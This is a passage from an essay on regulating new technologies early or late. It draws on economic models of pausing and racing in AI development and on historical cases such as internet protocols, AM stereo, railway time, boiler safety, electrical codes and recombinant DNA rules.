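Koh and Sanguanmoo call one version of this problem "weak optimism". Each year without a disaster makes a company just confident enough to continue, while society, given the same evidence, would prefer to stop. They show that if a regulator relies on an ordinary tax on development, society's losses can be unlimited. They recommend a hard quota, which the company can't exceed unless the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

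If neither tests nor use can reveal a danger, people learn nothing by waiting. Waiting may still be worthwhile if they use the time to make the technology safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at almost everything, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75 percent. A regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1 percent a month and to delay each advance by no more than 12 months.

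Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to keep it under that limit. If all the developer's computing power went into their work, this would take about 17 months of the 30 available. If their research were half as productive as Gan supposes, it would take about 34 months, and no rule could keep the danger under the limit within the time available. The right length for a pause depends most on how productive safety research is, but nobody has measured that in these terms, so anyone who proposes a particular length has to guess it.

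Delay also has a downside. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the technology quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist in this argument. Someone who also cares about future generations would have more reason to wait, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

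### Rival countries

The 12-month limit in Gan's scenario is the time a rival would need to catch up, but the rival makes no decisions in the model. The models by Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo don't include a rival country.

Suppose two countries have the irreversible technology from the two-period example, and one country's deployment is enough to do the full damage to both. If both wait until they know whether it is harmful, each gets 9. If both deploy, each gets 6. A country that waits while the other deploys gets −3, because it suffers any harm and misses a period of benefits. Waiting therefore makes sense for each country only if it trusts the other to wait too. If being first also brings a prize worth more than 3, a country does better by deploying even when it is sure the other will wait.

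*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the same problem among AI companies, which compete for the prize but share the risk of catastrophe. It finds that when racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies may race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) notes that standard option theory predicts delay when the stakes are this uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up.

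A country with a lead can still wait for a while on its own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that it can pause for at most about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That figure largely reflects the model's assumption that the follower needs about a year to catch up. But however long the lead is, a country acting alone can't wait much longer than that without losing it. A longer delay would need an agreement with its rivals and a way to check that they keep it. This is a good argument for the kind of international body that Hughes and Wilson proposed, though such a body would be no easier to build.

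## Do compatibility standards emerge without a central authority?

Engineers and companies often work out compatibility standards without a central authority, and sceptics of early regulation often cite examples such as the internet's protocols. But governments played a larger part in the famous examples than is usually acknowledged. The US government paid for the internet's protocols and made its contractors use them, and American railways agreed on time zones largely to keep Congress from acting.

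### Why companies want to match

Suppose two companies, North and South, are about to sell video recorders, and each has designed its own tape format. Customers will buy more recorders if every tape fits every machine, but each company would prefer its own format to be the shared one. The table gives hypothetical profits in millions of dollars.

| | South uses North's format | South uses its own format |
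|---|---|---|
| North uses its own format | North 10, South 7 | North 3, South 3 |
| North uses South's format | North 0, South 0 | North 7, South 10 |

If both companies use North's format, South earns 7. It would earn only 3 by going back to its own format, so it stays, and nobody has to enforce the agreement. The same holds for North if both use South's format. Economists call this a coordination game, and it explains why a compatibility standard can last without a regulator.

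Reaching agreement is harder because each company wants the other to give way. If they choose at the same moment without consulting each other, in one equilibrium each company keeps its own format five times in seven. Their recorders are then incompatible 59 percent of the time, and each company earns 5 on average, less than the 7 it would get by agreeing to the other's format. North could pay for South's agreement, for instance by licensing its format cheaply. If North gave up 1.5 to South, both would earn 8.5.

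*Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) classifies cases by how much companies want a shared standard and how strongly each prefers a particular one. Early American carmakers badly needed common parts and cared little whose design they used, so they cooperated. Makers of VHS and Beta video recorders strongly preferred different standards, which leads to bargaining or competition for buyers. A dominant company may not want a standard at all. Ashton-Tate tried to stop its popular database language, dBase, from becoming a standard, presumably because compatible products would have helped its rivals. With standards for time or weights, everyone may gain a little but nobody gains enough to do the work, so a government may have to step in.

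### TCP/IP and OSI

In the 1970s an international group of researchers agreed on a protocol, a shared set of rules that would let different computer networks exchange data. In 1975 they submitted it to the committee that set world standards for telecommunications. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned in discouragement and went to work for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed the development of the protocols now known as TCP/IP. The historian Andrew Russell tells this story in *OSI*, published in IEEE Spectrum.

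Many of Cerf's former colleagues backed a rival project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 1977, representatives of the British computer industry proposed it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), hoping to reduce the dominance of IBM and the telephone monopolies. OSI's chairman, Charles Bachman, divided computer communication into seven layers, from cables up to applications such as email, so that separate committees could work on each.

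Any interested party could take part, which slowed the work. IBM's delegates skilfully steered discussions towards their company's interests. Computer and telephone engineers couldn't agree on the basic way to send data, so they included both methods, which made the system larger and more complicated. Delegates even argued over whether a standard should read "you will comply" or "you should comply".

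Most governments favoured OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, the European Commission and most European governments refused to fund research on the internet. In 1985 the US Defense Department accepted advice to move from TCP/IP to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990, under a policy known as GOSIP.

By then OSI was badly late. In 1989 one of its advocates, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Companies could use TCP/IP for free, while makers of OSI equipment had to buy paper copies of the standards from ISO. Cerf recalled in *GOSIP & compliance* (2022) that a review panel found the two systems' main protocols similar and recommended letting agencies use TCP/IP instead. He thought the mandate had faded by 1993, though he had found no letters to confirm this.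 By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the global standard.

Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, attributes the outcome largely to working methods. Internet engineers, including Crocker, tended to build prototypes while writing the specifications, so they could see what worked. They went ahead once nearly everyone agreed, while OSI's committees sought unanimity. As a result, OSI became "the union of everyone's wish list", and the internet protocols contained only what most people wanted. Besen and Saloner report that ISO's formal rules required approval from only 75 percent of participating members, so Crocker is probably describing how the committees worked in practice.

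Russell describes a government role in TCP/IP's adoption that sceptics of central direction tend to leave out. Ample federal money shielded Cerf and Robert Kahn from the international politics that slowed OSI. Defence agencies paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. Then, on 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, and its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. This solved the coordination game for everyone on that network, because nobody had to guess which protocol the others would use.

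Crocker replies that central funding didn't mean central decisions, since highly independent participants still had to agree on most things. Both accounts can be true, because the Defense Department left much of the design to the engineers but paid them and set the date of the switch. Its order applied only to its own contractors, and other businesses were free to choose. *The Business of Internetworking*, a 2022 history of the industry, gives much of the credit for what followed to private companies such as 3Com and Cisco, which helped develop standards and sold products to large organisations.

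The internet is therefore poor evidence that standards can do without government, but better evidence against letting one body choose them early. If the world had given a single regulator authority over computer networks in 1975, that regulator might well have been the telephone committee that rejected the researchers' protocol. Governments later favoured OSI, a design that few people had used.

A standard that wins through use can also be hard to replace. The designers of TCP/IP hadn't anticipated the limits of its addressing system, and in 1996 engineers defined a new version, IPv6. In 2013 it carried only about 1 percent of internet traffic. By then no agency could set a date and disconnect everyone who hadn't switched, as ARPA had done thirty years earlier.

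### AM and FM stereo

The US government had chosen broadcasting standards since the 1920s, but in 1961 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declined to set one for AM stereo because it saw little evidence that the public needed it or that the industry wanted it. That same year, the FCC set a standard for FM stereo that combined designs from General Electric and Zenith.

The FCC took up the question again in 1977. In April 1980 the commissioners voted 4 to 2 for a system made by Magnavox (Braun, 1994, *AM Stereo and the FCC*). Broadcasters objected, and within months the FCC admitted that it couldn't defend its choice. In March 1982, in what it called a "bold new step", it decided to allow any system that met minimal rules against interference, which left five incompatible systems to compete.

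Few broadcasters or radio makers wanted to invest in a system that might lose, and the FCC's *AM Stereo Broadcasting* attributes the delay to this caution. The competing companies were also fighting long lawsuits at the time. According to Besen and Saloner, some of them persuaded the FCC to revoke its approval of a rival system made by Harris, so stations using it had to stop broadcasting in stereo. Harris later gave up, and those stations switched to Motorola's system. Braun, who was promoting one of them at the time, thinks his campaigns probably added to the public's confusion.

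The broadcasters' trade association might have chosen an AM stereo standard privately, but it apparently declined because it feared an antitrust case unless it adopted expensive procedures to make its choice look fair. After nearly a decade of competition, only about 16 percent of AM stations had adopted stereo.

In 1992 Congress gave the FCC a year to choose one AM stereo system, and in 1993 the FCC chose Motorola's. By then 591 stations used it, 37 used Harris's and fewer than 20 used one designed by the engineer Leonard Kahn. Magnavox's system, the FCC's original choice, had disappeared. In its *Supplemental Order* (1994), the FCC concluded that the market had already converged on Motorola. This was true in the narrow sense that more than nine in ten stereo stations used Motorola's system. But one objector complained that car buyers had never had a choice, because only Motorola's system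 was available in car radios.

The lack of a standard for AM stereo may not explain why AM declined while FM, which had a standard, flourished. FM had become the dominant band by the mid-1970s, before the FCC reopened the question of AM stereo. The FCC's decision in 1961 to help FM and not AM may have mattered more than its indecision in the 1980s. Braun accepts that AM stereo might have made little difference to listeners even with a single standard, and anyone who wanted music in stereo could already find it on FM. The split market almost certainly slowed AM stereo down, but nobody can say how many listeners AM radio lost as a result.

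### Railway time

In the early 1880s American railways ran on dozens of different times, so a large station might need several clocks. Of 316 railways, 208 used the local time of one of eight cities, and the rest used the times of 41 other cities (Bartky 1989, *The Adoption of Standard Time*).

Milliken (2024), in *Whose Time is it Anyway?*, describes how the railways introduced standard time themselves. On 11 October 1883, a majority of the railway officials meeting in Chicago voted for William F. Allen's plan to divide the continent into zones one hour apart. The railways reset their clocks on 18 November. Most cities adopted the new time immediately, and many others followed within a year. Congress did not make the zones law until 1918.

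Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private certifiers of AI companies, treats this as a precedent. Freedman says in *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* that train collisions had become increasingly frequent under the old system. Bartky rejects the idea that safety required a common time. Railways controlled their trains by telegraph, and each could use any time as long as all its own trains kept to it. Their managers were so content that in 1873 they turned down a plan much like the one they later adopted.

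The railways changed their minds under pressure from scientists. In 1874 the meteorologist Cleveland Abbe collected reports of a display of northern lights from about a hundred places and struggled to work out when each observer had seen it. He began campaigning for uniform time, and by the early 1880s there were proposals for federal action. Bartky concludes that the railways acted in response and so kept the government out of timekeeping for more than thirty years.

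This fits Besen and Saloner's view of time as a standard that everybody would find useful and nobody wants to organise. The prospect of a law gave the railways a reason to organise it. They were also removing an inconvenience at little cost to themselves, whereas a safety standard often requires companies to spend money protecting strangers. Most large cities moved their clocks by only a few minutes, but some residents still resisted where the change was larger, and parts of the country kept two systems until 1918.

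### Mobile phones in Europe and the United States

Europe and the United States have each tried both approaches to mobile phones. In the early 1980s the FCC approved a single standard for analogue phones. Most European countries had their own systems, so travellers often couldn't use their phones abroad. For digital phones, Europe mandated one standard and the United States let operators choose.

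*Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how Europe and the United States adopted digital mobile phone standards. European telecommunications authorities began work on a common digital system in 1982. In 1987 operators from 13 countries agreed to deploy it under the name GSM, and European law reserved radio frequencies for it. By the end of 1993 GSM had more than a million users in Europe. The United States didn't finish its first auction of frequencies for the new digital services until March 1995, and its operators then chose among four standards.

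The late auction explains part of Europe's lead, so the dates alone don't measure the effect of the mandate. Broader studies disagree about that effect. Gruber and Verboven (2000), in *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation*, compared 140 countries between 1981 and 1997 and found that a single standard sped up the spread of analogue phones but had no significant effect on digital ones. *Entry, standards and competition* corrected for differences between countries that adopted digital phones early and late, and found that standardisation did speed up the arrival and spread of digital phones.

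A single standard may have mattered less for phones than for video recorders because American operators connected their networks, so customers of different operators could call each other even though their handsets were incompatible. Gandal and colleagues think a shared standard matters mainly when some operators cover much more territory than others, because it lets customers use their phones on another company's network when they travel.

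The American contest also sustained CDMA, a technology Europe had passed over. Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, note that both main competing standards for the next generation of phones were based on CDMA, including the one Europe favoured. They also report that Europe's early lead in take-up and coverage later disappeared. Cabral and Salant, in *Evolving Technologies and Standard*, suggest that competition might help research because, when every company uses the same standard, each can leave the others to pay for improving it. Europe may therefore have gained early from its mandate and later from research that American competition had encouraged.

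### When markets settle on a standard

A market can usually settle on a standard by itself if one technology is clearly better, or if companies care more about being compatible than about whose format wins. Besen and Johnson (1986), in *Compatibility Standards, Competition, and Innovation in the Broadcasting Industry*, conclude that a formal process may be especially important when users don't know what other users want and no technology is clearly preferred. AM stereo in 1982 seems to have met both conditions. A private standards body can also bring people to agreement, so a government doesn't have to run the process.

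Besen and Johnson advise against compulsory standards while a technology is changing rapidly. Computer networking was changing rapidly when the US government ordered its agencies to buy OSI products, and protocols for AI agents are changing rapidly now. Besen and Johnson also think the case for compulsion is weakest when people use a technology for very different purposes, because one standard may suit only some users.

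This advice can conflict, because a market may most need help while the technology is still changing. Cabral and Kretschmer study the problem with a model in which a government knows one of two standards is better but not which. It learns from what people buy, because more people prefer the better standard. A government that cares only about existing users should support the leading standard immediately if its lead is large. A government that cares only about future users should wait until buyers are about to settle on one standard, then support the one that is behind.

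In the second case, the best amount of help is enough to halve the lead. If the leading standard is 40 customers ahead, the government should buy or subsidise 20 units of the trailing one. A leader that is better will probably still win, and if it is worse, buyers have another chance to find out.

Waiting works well in this model partly because a new customer arrives every period and always buys one of the two standards. Most AM stations bought none of the five systems on offer, so the FCC had much less to learn from.

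## Do safety standards emerge without compulsion?

Safety standards sometimes emerge without compulsion, usually because someone who would have to pay for an accident can inspect the machinery. British insurers made factory boilers safer in the nineteenth century, although no law required it. American insurers had much less success with factory boilers, and American steamboats became much safer soon after Congress set exact rules for them.

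### Why companies don't agree to be careful

A company that saves money on safety may lose nothing, because the damage falls on other people, whereas one that picked the wrong video format lost its own customers.

Suppose North and South now make steam boilers. A safer design costs each company $2 million a year. If only one company adopts it, that company also loses $1 million of profit to its rival. Each company that doesn't adopt it causes an average of $5 million of damage a year to people living near the boilers, and pays for none of it. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

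| | South is careful | South is careless |
|---|---|---|
| North is careful | North 8, South 8; neighbours lose 0 | North 7, South 11; neighbours lose 5 |
| North is careless | North 11, South 7; neighbours lose 5 | North 10, South 10; neighbours lose 10 |

North and South each earn 3 more by being careless, whatever the other does. If both are careful, society as a whole is 6 better off than if both are careless, but the two companies together are 4 worse off. So they wouldn't adopt a safety standard even if they could meet and make binding promises, whereas in the coordination game over tape formats they only needed to agree.

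The result changes if accidents frighten customers away from the whole industry. Suppose each careless company costs itself and its rival $2 million each in lost sales. Each company then earns $6 million if both are careless and $8 million if both are careful, so both would welcome a rule requiring care. But a company that broke the rule while its rival obeyed would earn $9 million, so someone would have to enforce it. Each company would be careful without enforcement only if its own carelessness cost it more than $3 million in lost sales.

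Lawsuits can also make it profitable for companies to be careful. In the original table, courts would have to make a careless company pay more than $3 million of the $5 million in damage. They can do this only if the victims can show who hurt them and the company has the money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the economic research and finds that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that harm customers than accidents that harm outsiders. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers have the most room to help with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders.

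### Steamboat boilers and two American laws

One historian estimates that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people.

The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but didn't specify what an inspector should check. Local federal judges chose the inspectors, whose only pay for the work was a $5 fee from each boat's owner. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

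The same law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, which should have made it easy for victims to win. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Robin Hanson's plan to control AI through liability would face the same problem if it didn't also require insurance.

The U.S. Congress wrote much more exact rules in 1852. Inspectors had to test the boilers of every passenger steamer once a year by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, with good iron walls a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so inspectors tested it at 165. High-pressure boilers needed metal plugs that would melt and release the steam if the boiler got too hot. They also needed enough water to cover the flues by four inches, even when the boat was standing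 still. The Treasury had to approve each inspector, and inspectors could license engineers.

Some owners supported the licensing. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, suggest that owners may have wanted to stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified men. If so, this was the version of the game in which companies want a rule but can't enforce it themselves.

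### Did the laws work?

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that an unregulated system had failed and that Congress gradually learned to correct it. Langlois and his co-authors questioned whether the unregulated system had failed. They combined a new count of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew had travelled. Explosions per million person-miles fell from about 0.101 in 1830 to 0.022 in 1837, 0.008 in 1852 and 0.002 in 1853. They concluded that boats had been getting steadily safer long before the government did anything effective.

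The year 1830 is a poor starting point because it was by far the worst in the series. The traffic estimate for that year also looks too low, since it falls by about a fifth even though the fleet grew. Five-year averages give a better picture.

| Period | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 | 0.24 |
| 1833–37, just before the first law | 0.023 | 0.22 |
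| 1839–43, just after it | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| 1848–52, just before the second law | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 1853–57, just after it | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Explosions became rarer before either law, but the death rate hardly changed. Both rates then fell by more than half after 1838, even though the inspections were mostly worthless. In the ten years before 1852, they improved little further.

Langlois and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the laws from the general trend, the boats' average age and how crowded they were. The 1838 law had no significant effect in any version, but this result depends on treating progress as a smooth trend, which absorbs the drop in explosions just after the law. The 1852 law's estimated effect was about 65 percent fewer explosions than the trend alone would have produced. They found no significant drop when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the law's date instead,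 which makes it more likely that the law was responsible.

They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law. The projected rate of explosions per mile was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only 1.7 times the actual rate in 1860. Over the eight years, the difference is roughly 80 explosions. The law seems to have brought forward an improvement that might have come anyway, but years later and after many more deaths.

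New equipment makes even this estimate uncertain. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that supplied the boilers with water ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that kept working when the boat stopped. Better water gauges were also spreading, and the law sped this up by requiring them.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have saved more lives than either law. In 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, in what may have been the first federal research grant. The researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and people on the rivers remained confused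 about the causes. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from the institute's.

The evidence for this suggestion is thin. The regression doesn't include a measure of research, and it shows no clear drop in explosions from 1850, when the knowledge should have begun to spread. Research may have helped mostly by improving the 1852 law, which regulated iron quality and the use of plugs that melt, both of which the institute had studied.

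Another explanation is exact rules and central enforcement. The contrast between the two laws supports the role of exact rules, but the evidence for central enforcement is weaker. Local officials still did most of the work after 1852, although nine supervising inspectors oversaw them (Stein 1992, *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*). In 1865 the badly overloaded *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died. Congress created a stronger national inspection service in 1871, but the figures on explosions stop in 1860, so they can't show whether it did better.

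Central officials at the Treasury also made a mistake by promoting the Evans safety guard, a device meant to warn automatically of a dangerous boiler. They had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855, but it apparently worked badly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how steamboat engineers called it a "humbug" and resented losing control of their own machinery. Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The 1852 law, which the Treasury was in charge of, still did well overall.

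### British insurers and French officials

France regulated steam boilers in 1823, before any had caused an accident there. Britain left factory boilers largely unregulated until 1902. Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* compares the results.

The French could act early partly because they were behind. They had only about 200 steam engines in the early 1820s, while Britain had thousands, and a new standard would have made many British owners replace equipment they had already bought. This is the power problem in Collingridge's dilemma. By 1828 French officials were setting the thickness of a boiler's walls with a formula:

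t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick.

In Britain, a group of Manchester industrialists founded an association in 1854 to inspect one another's boilers, fearing that the government would regulate them if they didn't. It offered five visits a year from an engineer but no insurance, because its leader thought that insured owners would become careless. The number of boilers it covered stayed below 2,000 in the 1860s. Its chief engineer had left in 1859 to set up a company that sold inspection and insurance together, and by 1865 that company covered more than 10,000 boilers. The company charged 17 shillings a year for inspecting each boiler and only 3 for insuring it.

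In the 1860s about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France, but only about 2 in 10,000 of those that British insurers inspected. This difference overstates what inspection achieved, since careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance. But Britain's overall rate also fell in the 1870s as insurance spread. French officials came once a year and looked only at the outside of the boiler. British insurers visited more often and paid more attention to rust and wear than to the original design.

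By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers, and the uninsured ones were more dangerous than the average French boiler. The figures compare four countries from 1882 to 1892.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Britain | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Without a compulsory standard, Britain did about as well as France on boiler explosions, which is good evidence for the sceptics of early regulation. The American figure, however, is a good reason not to rely on insurers everywhere. The United States had a specialist boiler insurer from the 1860s, but it attracted too few customers to have the same effect. Many American boilers were also of poor quality and were used in remote sawmills, where nobody supervised them closely.

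French and British regulation grew more alike over time. In 1865 France dropped its rule on thickness, partly under pressure from industry, and in 1880 it required a full inspection every year without saying who should do it. Owners' associations modelled on the Manchester one took on much of the work.

### Whom the rules protected

The French standards began as a compromise between two groups of wealthy Parisians. Industrialists wanted to run gasworks and steam engines in the city, and property owners didn't want them next door. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built the largest gas tank in the world in central Paris. Closing it would have meant paying him heavy compensation, so the government asked the Academy of Sciences for safety rules instead. In 1823 a minister tried to ban high-pressure steam engines near homes, and the government again set a standard instead.

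Fressoz argues that these rules made the machines safer but also made it legal to keep them in cities across France. Neighbours lost much of their power to object to a machine that met the standard. Companies in any industry could want regulation for the same reason.

The Academy's experts assumed that workers caused most accidents, so they put a safety valve out of the workers' reach. Enginemen disliked this. One steamboat mechanic said his captain had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous, and he wanted the right to refuse. After an explosion, French inspectors tended to blame workers, since a neglected boiler would have reflected badly on the inspectors. British insurers blamed owners, who would then need more insurance. The insurers' interest happened to encourage maintenance.

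London's gas companies show the risk of leaving safety to owners. They told Parliament they already had every reason to prevent leaks, which wasted gas they could sell. Yet one works stored gas in old beer barrels and another in huge sacks. In 1865 a gas tank exploded and killed 12 people. London set up a board to supervise the works in 1872, about fifty years after Paris had rules.

### How a private boiler code became law

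In the United States, engineers wrote the standard that finally covered factory boilers. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, as owners ran larger machines at higher pressures. In 1905 a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, blew up and killed 58 people. A five-member board then drafted a short set of rules, including a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and the state legislature endorsed them.

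The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a national code in 1914. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes opposition from some manufacturers who rejected limits on pressure, railway managers who wanted different inspection rules, and a Philadelphia boilermaker who accused the society of trying to sabotage his business.

A professional society couldn't force anyone to follow its boiler code, but states and cities did by writing it into their laws. These laws also gave manufacturers a reason to support the code, because a company that sold boilers in several states would rather meet one standard than a different one in each. The safety standard then became a compatibility standard too, but only after some states had made safety compulsory.

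The ASME boiler code is a good example of private experts writing better rules than a legislature probably could have, but it is much weaker evidence that safety standards emerge without compulsion. ASME was founded in 1880 and was discussing uniform boiler tests by 1885, but it took a disaster and a state law to produce a code that people had to follow.

### Electrical fires and electrical wires

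Fire insurers paid when a building burned down, so they had a direct reason to care about electrical wiring. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for installing it, and insurers charged less for buildings that complied. Insurers also paid for a testing laboratory, now called Underwriters Laboratories, which published a list of approved fittings in 1898. Engineers, insurers and others agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, and governments later based laws on it.

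Insurers had little reason to protect someone who touched a fallen wire in the street. After several deaths in New York, the city ordered companies to put dangerous wires underground. Some companies sued to block the order, but the city won. Around New Year 1890, much of the city had no electric light while the work went on.

A private standard therefore emerged for electrical fires, but the wires required a public order. Thomas Edison used the deaths to argue for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold, and he opposed putting the wires underground.

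### Voluntary schemes beside a regulator

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies saw that one operator's mistake could ruin all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and grades them. The industry's insurer, which its members own, covers only companies that belong to INPO and uses the inspections to set premiums.

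Trout considers INPO's scheme an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it depends partly on the government. The federal regulator can take away a plant's licence. INPO once used this power indirectly by passing damaging information about a plant's owner to the regulator, and two of the owner's top executives lost their jobs. Researchers who studied the scheme think it would weaken if companies stopped fearing stricter regulation.

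A shared interest in safety wasn't enough to make American nuclear operators monitor one another effectively. Since 1975, federal law had required all of them to contribute if one had a very large accident, so each company had a financial reason to watch the others. They also had liability insurance. But they built an effective monitoring system only after the Three Mile Island accident.

Aviation also combines binding rules with practices that began voluntarily. Airlines started training crews in teamwork after crashes in which a junior officer had noticed a problem but failed to make the captain listen. Regulators now require this training for all flight crew, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022). American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional.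 The Forum proposes confidential databases for AI as well.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary schemes can make AI safer by using the companies' own expertise. They make recommendations to both national regulators and industry groups. In both industries the schemes worked beside a regulator that could ground an aircraft or close a reactor, so these cases provide little evidence of how well a voluntary scheme would work alone.

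### Accidents people could learn from

Boilers exploded often and in public. On the western rivers, about 16 exploded in 1852 and 5 in 1853, enough for a historian to detect a change within a few years. Insurers could compare thousands of boilers and charge more for the dangerous ones. Even after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded, people could investigate, change the law and keep using steam.

When accidents are rare, it takes much longer to find out whether a rule works, because a period without accidents may be luck, as with the nine successful flights *Challenger* made before it was destroyed. The nuclear industry partly avoided this problem because Three Mile Island was a serious accident with no detectable health effects, and because inspectors can study small faults that might lead to large ones. Studying small faults works only if they resemble the causes of the large ones.

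Harm that appears slowly is also difficult for insurers. People who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often fell ill decades later, too late for higher premiums to change what their employers had done. Trout finds that insurers can usually price a known danger, even with little data, but struggle with dangers nobody has imagined. Trout also puts the most that commercial insurance can pay at about $20 billion, so the possibility of losses above that amount gives an insurer no extra reason to inspect.

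## Genetic modification: research guidelines, crop law and embryo editing

The history of genetic modification is a better test of early regulation than that of boilers, because biologists wrote the first rules for it before it had hurt anyone, while legislators wrote most boiler laws after boilers had killed people. The rules for laboratories loosened within a few years of their adoption, but Europe's rules for crops took decades to loosen.

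### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had a much easier way to join DNA from different species (recombinant DNA), so any competent laboratory could soon have tried a similar experiment.

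In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they didn't naturally carry, or that copied the DNA of animal viruses inside bacteria. No law backed the request. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) quotes Berg's later recollection that the pause was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". Berg is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible because few laboratories could do this work in 1974 and their researchers mostly knew one another.

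About 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that research should resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment, with levels P1 to P4, kept bacteria in the laboratory. Biological containment, with levels EK1 to EK3, used bacteria that would die if they got out. The table gives some of the 1976 requirements for putting random fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*.

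| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1: an ordinary bench and good practice | EK1: the standard laboratory strain |
| Plants | P2: restricted access during the work | EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3: air flows inward and work takes place in safety cabinets | EK2: at most one cell in 100 million survives outside |
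| Monkeys, apes and people | P4: airlocks, showers and sealed glove boxes | EK2 |

Precautions were stricter when the DNA came from a species more closely related to humans, because such DNA seemed more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. This was a reasonable guess that nobody had tested.

The guidelines also hindered some researchers. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to go to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to find a P4 room where they could try to copy the human insulin gene, but they copied the rat gene by mistake. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company, succeeded first. They had built the human gene from chemicals, which let them avoid the strictest precautions.

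Evidence soon replaced the guesses. Specialists in infectious disease concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* in a maximum-security laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by early 1980 most experiments with the standard strain needed only P1. In 1982 NIH replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review.

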